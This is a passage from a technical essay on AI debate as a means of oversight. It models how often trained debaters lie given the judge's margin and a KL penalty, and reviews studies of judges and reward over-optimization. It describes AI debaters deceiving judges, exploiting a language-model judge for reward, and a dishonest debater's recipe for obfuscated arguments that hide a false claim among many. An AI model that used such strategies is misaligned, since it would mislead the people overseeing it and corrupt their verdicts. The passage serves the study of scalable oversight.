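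A developer who adopts Huang and colleagues' method brings back the residue, at least formally. But they prove that their guarantees hold for any positive KL weight up to the chi-squared weight, and a small KL weight leaves very little lying. With a margin of 0.25, a reference policy that lies 20% of the time, a chi-squared weight of 0.1 and a KL weight of 0.001, the debater lies about once in 10⁵⁵ questions.

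Reversing the KL divergence, so that it measures the reference's departure from the debater, makes the residue harder to remove. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the solution for this version, where probabilities depend on rewards through a fraction instead of an exponential. In the two-answer game, the rate of lying is roughly τρ/m when it is small. At a margin m of 0.25 and a temperature τ of 0.01, the rate is 0.8%, compared with a few in a trillion with the usual KL divergence.

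### Removing falsehoods from the reference

The KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives an answer the reference never gives. If the reference gave zero probability to every false answer, the equilibrium would be purely honest at any temperature, even on questions where the judge favours a lie.

To build such a reference, a developer would have to know every false answer to every question, in every phrasing. Debate is meant for questions where nobody has that knowledge, and a developer who had it could train the model directly on the correct answers.

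It is much easier to filter answers by likelihood than by truth. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) proposes models that learn from data how many unlikely words to exclude, and give those words zero probability. But such a filter removes unusual answers whether or not they are true. If the reference gives the true answer once in a thousand attempts, keeping only the likeliest 95% of its answers would remove it, and the KL penalty would then stop training from recovering it.

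A partial filter that removes 90% of the probability of each false answer would still divide the odds of lying by about ten. With a margin of 0.25, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.052. But a real filter would probably miss the falsehoods that deceive the judge. In the earlier example, the reference gives crude falsehoods 19% of the time and a persuasive one 1% of the time. A filter that catches every crude falsehood removes 95% of the false probability but cuts the rate of lying only from 1.2% to 0.75%.

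A developer could combine several reference models in the hope that their errors differ. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that penalizing divergence from several references at once is equivalent to penalizing divergence from their weighted geometric mean. If one model lies 40% of the time on a question and another 5%, their equal-weighted combination lies about 16% of the time, which is worse than using the better model alone. Because a geometric mean is zero if any of its components is zero, the combination excludes every answer, true or false, that at least one model excludes.

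### A temperature for each question

A single temperature has to serve questions with very different margins. If a developer knew m and ρ for a question, they could choose the temperature that holds the rate of lying at a target ε₀:

τ = m / [logit ρ − logit ε₀], where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose the target is a 1% chance of lying. For a question with a margin of 0.4 and a reference that lies 5% of the time, meeting the target requires a temperature of about 0.24. If the margin is 0.05 and the reference lies 40% of the time, the required temperature is about 0.012. At 0.24, the debater would lie on the second question 35% of the time. A temperature of 0.012 would meet the target on both questions, but it would leave little protection on the first if the developer had misjudged the margin.

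If the judge favours the falsehood and the reference already lies more often than the target, no temperature can meet the target, because even the strongest penalty only holds the debater to the reference's rate. Getting the sign of the margin wrong is particularly serious. If the developer believed the second question's margin was 0.05 when it was really −0.05, the temperature chosen to hold lying at 1% would produce lying 98% of the time. The developer can't measure the margin or the reference's rate of lying without knowing which answers are true, so the method works best on questions similar to ones that already have an answer key.

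Setting penalties question by question is feasible in itself. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that a well-known training objective, pass@k, already does this implicitly. Under pass@k, a model succeeds on a problem if at least one of its k attempts is correct. They show that the best policy under a KL penalty has the usual exponential form, but with an effective temperature that differs between prompts:

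τ_eff = τ / [k(1 − p\*)^(k−1)].

Here p\* is the model's rate of success on a single attempt after training. It is the only solution of

k(1 − p\*)^(k−1) = τ · [logit p\* − logit p_ref],

where p_ref is the reference's rate of success. Ordinary training with this temperature on each prompt has exactly the same optimum as pass@k training, because both objectives treat each prompt separately. The equations give the following results for k = 4 and τ = 0.5:

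| Reference's success rate | Ordinary training | Pass@4 training | Effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 24% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% | 128 |

On the hard prompt, pass@4 weakens the penalty and the model improves much more. On the easy prompt, four attempts almost always include a correct answer even without training, so there is almost nothing to gain and the penalty becomes very large. As a result, the model answers wrongly 9.9% of the time instead of 1.5%.

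That suits the purpose of pass@k, which is to solve as many problems as possible given several attempts. Pass@k is a poor objective for a debater whose single opening answer goes straight to the user. In Matrenok and colleagues' tests on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, models trained with k above 1 typically improved less on a single attempt than models trained the ordinary way, but did better when allowed many attempts.

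Before training, Matrenok and colleagues sample answers to each prompt from the reference, check them, and compute the prompt's penalty from the share that are correct. This took at most 5% of the training time. The same steps would work with the formula for a fixed rate of lying, provided that the developer can check the answers and estimate the judge's margin. If the developer let the judge check the answers, the calibration would count every falsehood that persuaded the judge as a correct answer.

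### Protection when the judge errs

The formula that preserves some lying where the judge is right also preserves some honesty where the judge is wrong, a benefit these remedies don't take into account. With a margin of −0.1, a reference that lies 20% of the time and a temperature of 0.1, the debater still tells the truth 60% of the time, whereas without the penalty it would always lie. The penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, including the truthful one's, however strongly the judge favours falsehood.

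This can make a positive temperature better than zero even for a developer who cares only about how often the system lies. Suppose the margin is 0.25 on 95% of questions and −0.1 on the rest, and the reference lies 20% of the time on every question. Without a penalty, the debaters lie on exactly the 5% of questions where the judge is wrong. At a temperature of 0.065, they lie on about 3.2% of questions overall, because the penalty prevents more lies on the misjudged questions than it adds on the others. At 0.1, the rate rises to 3.9%.

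The KL penalty's benefit depends on the judge being less decisive when wrong than when right. If the margins were 0.1 on the 95% of questions the judge gets right and −0.25 on the 5% it gets wrong, the debaters would lie on 11.8% of questions at a temperature of 0.1 and on 5% without the penalty.

Experiments confirm that a KL penalty can protect a model from a bad judge. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one and checked the format. The other used a language model as a judge of correctness. The table gives the trained models' true accuracy on test problems:

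| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger model scored 37.5% before training. Training it against the judge without a penalty destroyed almost all of that ability, because the model learned to exploit the judge instead. With the KL penalty, it improved. When the reward came from the program, the penalty made little difference to the larger model, but the smaller one scored lower with it. The larger model's loss of ability without the penalty is less certain than it looks, because Ackermann and colleagues report repeated runs only for the smaller model. Their judge also saw the correct answer to each problem, which a debate judge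 would not.

The last column covers gradient regularization, a possible substitute for the KL penalty. It penalizes the size of the gradient that training follows, which steers the model away from policies whose reward would drop sharply after a small change, such as those that rely on a judge's response to a particular odd piece of formatting. The method doesn't tie the model to a reference, so it wouldn't produce the residue described by the odds formula. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour wrong answers that earn high rewards across a broad region. A falsehood that convinces the judge in almost any wording would be one example, and debate is likely to reward such falsehoods.

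### When the KL penalty protects too little

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites the finding of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that when a policy maximizes an imperfect reward, its performance by the true standard begins to fall if it moves too far from its reference. The KL penalty limits that distance, but several researchers argue that it does so too weakly.

Huang and colleagues point out that a KL penalty lets an answer become up to exp(R/β) times as common as in the reference, while their mixed penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. With rewards between 0 and 1 (R = 1) and a penalty weight β of 0.1, those factors are about 22,000 and 11. The developer has little data on answers that the reference rarely gives, so their estimated rewards are more likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that their method learns a policy nearly as good as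 any that the data cover well, and they construct an example in which no setting of a standard KL-based method performs comparably.

Debate would get a weaker version of that guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that the original guarantee is impossible in preference games like the one Munos and colleagues study, and their self-play method for these games needs better data coverage to succeed.

The chi-squared penalty limits how much an answer's probability can grow more tightly than the KL penalty does, and this also applies to true answers that the reference rarely gives. Suppose again that the reference gives the true answer once in a thousand attempts and the judge never errs. At a weight of 0.1, the true answer rises from 0.1% to 13% under the KL penalty, but only to 0.6% under the pure chi-squared penalty. So although chi-squared removes the residue when the reference is already fairly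 honest, it leaves a larger one than KL when the reference is usually wrong.

Kwa and colleagues identify a more extreme failure. They model the reward as true utility plus an error, and study how much the penalty helps when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their central theorem is that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

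The construction takes all answers with a reward above some large number t and raises their combined probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The divergence rises by about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the added divergence approaches zero as t increases. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference, a policy that gives rewards above a million for one in 100,000 answers has an average reward at least 10 higher than the reference, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, the same change would have a divergence of about 10.

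When the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, a policy of this kind earns an enormous reward while being no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises utility without limit.

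Their tests suggest that existing reward models are safer because their rewards are light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They note that a more powerful search might find worse cases.

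The extreme form of the theorem can't apply to a debater rewarded with its chance of winning, because that reward never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as a way to prevent the failure. Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy at a divergence of 0.0003 can't change its average reward by more than about 0.012 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But rewarding debaters with the logarithm of the judge's odds would make the reward unbounded again, since those odds grow without limit as the judge approaches certainty.

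Bounded rewards have a drawback, which Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading program. If its rewards were cut off at a limit, the program would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. Similarly, a debate reward that depends only on who wins penalizes a trivial error and a disastrous one equally.

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy than the assumption about tails. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it, and they suspect this explains why over-optimization occurs even with light-tailed rewards. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only among mediocre answers. Selecting for very high reward then yields mediocre answers whose error happened to be large and positive. A debate judge who finds particular falsehoods convincing also makes errors that depend on whether an answer is true, and bounding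 the reward doesn't remove that dependence.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, and suggests that optimizing only up to a certain quantile would be safer. In debate, this could mean sampling from the half of the reference's answers that the judge rates highest. If the reference lies 20% of the time and the judge prefers the truth, that half contains no lies. If the judge prefers the lie, the rate of lying doubles to 40%, which is the maximum under this method.

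Another option is to replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. At orders above 1, it gives more weight to answers that have become much more common than in the reference. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting this divergence limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as the 1/t³ example. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, higher-order penalties kept the reward used in training closer to the true one than KL did.

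The Rényi penalty also has a finite slope at full honesty. At order 2, this slope is exactly 2τ, whatever the reference's rate of lying. If the reference lies no more than half the time, pure honesty is an equilibrium of the symmetric game whenever the judge's margin is at least 2τ. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, the judge would have to pick the truth in at least 70% of disagreements.

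## Whether the residue gathers on hard-to-judge questions

A debater that is honest on average may still lie often on some kinds of question, because the penalized optimum is separate for each question. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exponential formula by fixing one prompt and finding the best policy for that prompt alone. According to *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an answer's reward minus τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)) is then the same for every answer to that prompt. The shared value can differ from one prompt to the next, so nothing in the objective evens out honesty between questions. (A real network uses the same parameters for all questions, which these derivations ignore.)

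Call a question hard to judge if the judge's margin is near zero or negative even after the debate, and easy if the margin is large and positive. Dividing the odds formula for a hard question by the one for an easy question gives

odds of lying (hard) / odds of lying (easy) = [reference odds (hard) / reference odds (easy)] · exp((m_easy − m_hard)/τ).

The bracketed term compares how often the reference policy lies on the two questions. The exponential term compares how well the judge handles them and grows quickly as the temperature falls.

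### What an average can hide

Suppose 80% of questions are easy, with a margin of 0.4 and a reference that lies 5% of the time. The other 20% are hard, with a margin of 0.05 and a reference that lies 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the bracket is about 12.7 and the exponential about 33, so the odds of lying are about 420 times higher on a hard question. Across temperatures, the results are:

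| Temperature (τ) | Lying on easy questions | Lying on hard questions | Lying overall | Hard questions' share of all lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% | 40% | 12% | 67% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 39% | 10.5% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 0.71% | 34% | 7.4% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.096% | 29% | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.002% | 20% | 3.9% | 99.96% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the debater is honest 94% of the time overall, but it lies on more than a quarter of the hard questions and on only about one easy question in a thousand. A developer who tested it on easy questions, which are the most likely to have an answer key, would underestimate how often it lies on hard questions by a factor of about 300.

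Lowering the temperature reduces lying on both kinds of question, but proportionally much faster on the easy ones. For a small increase in 1/τ, the rate of lying falls by a fraction proportional to m(1 − ε). This factor is at least 0.38 for the easy questions here and at most 0.05 for the hard ones, so the hard questions' share of the lying rises at every step.

Most of this concentration comes from the judge. If the reference lied on 12% of both kinds of question, so that only the margins differed, the hard questions would account for 88% of the lies at a temperature of 0.1. If the margins were equal and positive and only the reference's error rates differed, the hard questions would account for at most 76% of the lies at any temperature.

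The results so far assume positive margins. If the judge slightly favours the falsehood on the hard questions, with a margin of −0.05, lowering the temperature reduces the overall rate of lying only at first. The rate falls from the reference's 12% to 9.8% at a temperature of 0.2, then rises to 12.9% at 0.05. As the temperature approaches zero, the debater lies on every hard question and no easy one, for an overall rate of 20%.

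### Hard questions that the reference gets right

A hard-to-judge question doesn't necessarily have a large residue. If the margin is zero or positive, the debater is at least as reliable as the reference, even if the judge can't tell the two answers apart.

Suppose the judge has no medical training and can't follow a debate about which of two rare diseases a mutation causes. The margin is then zero, but the reference has learned the answer from many textbooks and gets it wrong only 1% of the time, so the debater also lies 1% of the time. Now suppose that 80% of the time the reference repeats the popular misconception that goldfish forget everything within seconds. An honest debater can refute this by citing experiments in which goldfish remembered a feeding signal for weeks. With a margin of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.1, the debater still repeats the misconception about 17% of the time.

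Here the easier question, the one about the misconception, has the larger residue because the reference policy is much more likely to lie on it. Its reference odds of lying are 396 times those on the medical question, and the difference in margins divides that ratio by exp(0.3/τ). The order therefore depends on the temperature τ. At a temperature of 0.1 the divisor is only 20, but at 0.05 it is 403, so the two rates are almost equal. Below that temperature, the debater lies more often on the medical question.

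The same reversal can happen across a whole set of questions. Suppose 70% are easy questions like those in the first example, 10% are misconceptions like the goldfish one, and 20% are hard questions that the reference gets right 99% of the time:

| Temperature (τ) | Lying overall | Share on easy questions | Share on misconceptions | Share on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 11.7% | 30% | 68% | 2% |
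| 0.1 | 1.9% | 3% | 86% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.30% | 0.4% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 0.20% | almost 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

At a temperature of 0.1, hard questions make up a fifth of the questions but account for only a tenth of the lies. At 0.02, they account for nearly all the lies, but the debater lies only once in 500 questions. The problem can therefore be small even when most of the lies are on hard questions, so a developer also needs to know how often the debater lies on those questions.

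For any two questions, the debater lies more often on the harder one exactly when

(m_easy − m_hard)/τ > logit ρ_easy − logit ρ_hard.

There is also an exact condition for a whole population. Taking logarithms of the odds formula gives logit ε = logit ρ − m/τ. The covariance between the log-odds of lying and the margin is therefore

Cov(logit ε, m) = Cov(logit ρ, m) − Var(m)/τ.

A negative value means that lying tends to be more likely where the judge is worse. If the reference is also worse on those questions, the first term is negative too and the concentration is stronger. If the reference's errors are unrelated to the margin, the second term alone produces the concentration. The pattern reverses only if the reference is much worse on questions that are easy to judge. For each increase of 0.1 in the margin, its odds of lying must grow on average by a factor of more than 2.7 at a temperature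 of 0.1, or more than 7.4 at a temperature of 0.05.

This condition is about log-odds, while the number of lies depends more on the questions with the highest rates of lying. A few stubborn misconceptions could account for most of the lies even when the covariance is negative.

Some common misconceptions are easy to refute, but they are unlikely to make up most of the questions for which developers want debate. Difficult subjects give both models and judges trouble. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides weak evidence of this, since judges did much worse when the model criticizing an answer was itself wrong, probably in part because those questions were harder.

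### Hard alone and hard after debate

A question can be very hard for a judge working alone and still have a large margin, as in the 8,051 example. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a judge that solved only 12.5% of a set of logic puzzles by itself became better at recognizing correct solutions when it could also read a critic's assessment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The residue depends on the margin after the debate, so difficulty beforehand is a poor way to identify the questions where lies survive.

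*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes questions that stay hard to judge even with debate. In its simplified debates, the world consists of a list of features, and each debater can truthfully reveal one feature per turn. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. Kovařík and Carey prove that honest answers are optimal if the truth depends on no more features than each debater has turns, but that the outcome can be as wrong as possible if it depends on even one more.

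Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its supports are sound, and all ten are. Before the debate, the judge gives each support an even chance of being sound. Each debater has five turns. The honest debater shows that five supports are sound, while the dishonest one talks about something else. The judge still sees only a 1 in 32 chance that the other five are all sound, and concludes that the bridge is unsafe. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

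If the judge always picks the answer it finds more likely, the true answer never wins when the debaters disagree about the bridge. This gives a margin of −0.5 in the symmetric game, the lowest possible. With a reference that lies 20% of the time and a temperature of 0.1, the debaters would lie 97% of the time. Yet the judge makes no mistake about any support, and five more turns would let the honest debater prove its case.

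If the question is instead whether the number of sound supports is even, the judge has no reason to favour either answer until it has seen all ten, because a single unseen support could change the result. The honest debater can show only five and its opponent won't help, so the judge has to guess and the margin is zero. In related cases, each new argument changes the judge's mind completely, and whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey also describe questions that let a dishonest debater stall by raising one doubt after another. Each doubt takes one turn to raise and at least one, sometimes several, to dispel, so the judge may run out of patience before the honest debater has answered them all.

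They suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak, a test that doesn't require knowing the answer. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The test would catch judges who side with the last speaker, but it would miss the failure in the bridge debate, where the judge reaches the same wrong conclusion whichever side starts.

Counting wins has a similar limitation. A developer can stage the same disagreement many times and count how often each answer wins. A result near 50% shows that the margin is near zero, even if nobody knows which answer is true. But if the judge picks one answer 90% of the time, the margin could be 0.4 or −0.4, depending on which answer is true. Developers can therefore more easily find questions on which the judge is guessing than questions on which it is confidently wrong, and a low temperature does the most harm on the latter.

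### Obfuscated arguments

Irving and colleagues intended that exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments would be enough to win, even if the opponent had made several. That rule helps the honest debater only if they can find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported from experiments with human debaters and judges that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

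They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A primality test shows that it is composite, but the honest debater can't name its factors, as it could with 8,051. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally plausible. At least one must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which to attack, since knowing would amount to progress on factoring the number.

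The dishonest debater can likewise claim that there is an error somewhere in the proof that the primality test works. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find an error would then be good evidence that the proof has none.

They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. The debater can defend each of them the same way with a new statement, producing four claims, still with exactly one false. Each further level doubles the number of claims, so after ten levels one claim in 1,024 is false. *An Approach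 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the opponent can do no better than guess at random where the flaw is.

We can translate this into a margin. Suppose the judge checks one randomly chosen claim from the dishonest argument, rejects the argument if that claim is false, and otherwise tosses a coin. With n claims, truth wins a disagreement with probability 1/2 + 1/(2n), so the margin is 1/(2n). For a reference that lies 20% of the time and a temperature of 0.1, the results are:

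| Levels | Claims | Judge's margin | Rate of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.125 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.031 | 15.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0005 | 19.9% |

Ten levels of obfuscation undo nearly all the honesty that training would otherwise have added. More checking helps only if the judge can examine a sizeable fraction of the claims. With 1,024 claims, 100 checks would raise the margin to just 0.049.

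The judge could avoid guessing if obfuscated arguments looked different from honest ones, but Barnes and Christiano found no reliable difference. In their debates about physics problems, honest arguments could also be long and depend on many steps. They mapped out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a step, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. A less precise judge may favour the falsehood, which would make the margin negative.

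The evidence is limited because Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the flawed arguments. Obfuscation also fails if the honest debater can convince the judge that its opponent could point out a flaw if there was one. That may be impossible when the debater's confidence comes from experience, such as having solved many similar problems.

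The problem also weakens the theoretical case for debate. The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a smaller class where a debater can write out a complete proof short enough for the judge to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing everything out is often impractical because a computation that is short for an AI system can be too long to write out in steps that people can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the side making the argument loses if neither debater can locate a flaw, which means rejecting some true claims.

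Obfuscation makes a question hard to judge without making it hard for the model to answer. In the cases that Barnes and Christiano describe, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano also think that experts can be justifiably confident in many answers that they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. A reference model with similar expertise might rarely lie on such questions. If so, and if obfuscation only reduces the margin to zero, the trained debater will rarely lie on them either.

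If obfuscation makes the margin negative, the reference's knowledge gives much less protection. For example, if the reference lies 1% of the time and the margin is −0.1, the debater lies 2.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but 60% of the time at 0.02.

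## What experiments show about judges' margins and models' errors

The odds formula predicts how often a debater lies on a question from the judge's margin and the reference's rate of false answers on that question. Experimenters usually publish averages over many questions. These give a rough idea of both quantities, but they don't show how either one varies between questions, or whether judges tend to fail on the same questions as models.

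### Human and AI judges after a debate

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that the country paid for exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic travel wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three turns. Judges picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

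Of the study's 507 human participants, 92 each judged one debate alone, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. In a separate group, a single model argued for one randomly assigned statement, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

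In the symmetric game, truth wins a disagreement with probability 1/2 + m, so a judge's accuracy minus one half is a rough estimate of the margin m. For the 92 human judges, this estimate is −0.09 before the debate and 0.08 after it. The table applies the same conversion to AI judges from the study. The last column gives the predicted rate of lying from the odds formula when the reference lies 20% of the time and the temperature is 0.1.

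| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Rough margin after debate | Predicted rate of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.08 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.46 | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 0.41 | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.40 | 0.44% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 0.35 | 0.76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
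| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −0.03 | 24% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant (for Claude Sonnet 4's fall, p = 0.068). The human figure comes from 92 judges, so sampling error alone could put the true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The predicted rate of lying would then range from about 25% at the lowest accuracy to about 4% at the highest.

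The AI judges' wide margins probably come more from memory than from debate. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judges had seen most of the facts in training, which would explain why they scored so well before reading anything. The human figure may be the better guide for the kinds of questions debate is meant to settle.

The conversion from accuracy to margin is only approximate, because Carro and colleagues assigned the sides and wrote the false statements themselves, whereas a debater in training chooses its own answer and is rewarded for finding falsehoods that win. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average falsehoods, not the worst ones a debater could find. They also used debaters that had not been trained to win debates. They worried that Claude's training to be truthful would pull the two sides towards the same position, so they told each debater to argue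 a consistent position.

Training could also widen the margin by improving the honest side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters quoted from a text that the judge couldn't see. Most wrong verdicts came after the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, usually by choosing bad quotations. Better debaters could fix that. But *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 failed debates on a logic task and traced 11 of them to logical errors by the judge. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge hadn't used the information.

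At low temperatures, small changes in a judge's accuracy have a large effect on the odds of lying. If training debaters lowered accuracy by five percentage points, the odds would rise by a factor of about 1.6 at a temperature of 0.1 and about 150 at 0.01.

An accurate average margin can also be badly misleading. As a judge, GPT-5.2 was right in 90.4% of its verdicts. If it has a 90.4% chance of being right on every question, the predicted rate of lying is 0.44%. If it is always right on 90.4% of questions and always wrong on the rest, the debater is predicted to lie on nearly all of the rest, and the overall rate is 9.5%. Carro and colleagues' data can't show which case is closer to the truth, because each AI judge saw only two debates about each pair of statements, with the debaters' order swapped.

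### Errors that judges share

Margins might differ between questions partly because of what judges believe before a debate. Before showing participants a debate, Carro and colleagues asked them about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Of the 92 human judges, 47 answered correctly, and their accuracy on the specific statements rose from 61.7% to 70.2% after the debate. The other 45 improved much more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but still picked the false statement more often than not.

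These accuracies correspond to margins of 0.20 and −0.06. If both kinds of judge are equally common on every question, a debater who doesn't know which kind it faces responds to the average margin. With the table's reference and temperature, it lies about 10% of the time. But popular misconceptions aren't spread evenly across questions. If all judges start out mistaken on half the questions and none do on the other half, the debater lies 30% of the time on the first half and 3% on the second, or about 17% overall.

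A shared belief can move AI judges' margins a long way. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges a false general belief in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debates to 5.6% after them, a margin of −0.44, at which a debater would lie about 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% under the same treatment. These judges may have been role-playing, because their instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

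Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), which shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that juries might reduce the risk if their members were diverse. If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 78% at p = 0.70 but only 41% at p = 0.44. A jury thus widens a positive margin and makes a negative one worse, which is why diversity matters. On a question where most members lean towards a falsehood, a jury helps only if its members can change one another's minds or if some members' votes count for more than others'.

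Carro and colleagues found some support for both the promise and the danger. When they grouped human judges who had read the same debate into threes, the majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%. However, panels made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly when expanded from three judges to seven.

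Letting the judges talk did not reliably help either. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, judges in the minority with the correct answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while judges in the minority with the false answer abandoned it 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models and personas, the pattern reversed: minority judges abandoned the correct answer 11.1% of the time and the false answer 27.8% of the time. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't show which caused the reversal.

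A developer might instead keep only the verdicts that judges are sure about. In a larger pool of human judges who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85. But only 27.6% of the judgments met that threshold. If every other debate counted as a tie, truth's advantage would be 0.276 × 0.25, or about 0.07, compared with 0.11 when all verdicts count. Confident verdicts are more reliable, but they are so rare that counting only them would give debaters a weaker reason to be honest.

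### Learning from wrong verdicts

Occasional random errors have little effect in the odds formula. If a judge with a margin of 0.25 gives the opposite verdict in a random 1% of debates, its margin falls to 0.245 and the predicted rate of lying rises from 2.0% to 2.1%. But the formula describes debaters who have already learned how the judge behaves. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies the learning process and finds that it can be far more fragile.

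In their model, a new question arrives in each round. One debater, the proposer, predicts the answer and defends it against a responder. The debaters then see the verdict, but never the true answer. They know a set of possible judges and have to work out from the verdicts which one they face. For each set, d is the largest number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make when every verdict comes from the real judge.

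Lechner and colleagues then allow up to k wrong verdicts. For every d, they construct a set of judges for which any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. They also give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any set with a finite d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers themselves, k wrong answers add about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly, so the learner's error rate eventually approaches the share of wrong answers. In debate, the error rate may stay above the share of wrong verdicts indefinitely. Ignoring constants, if the judge errs in 1% of rounds and d is 10, the debaters could err in 10%.

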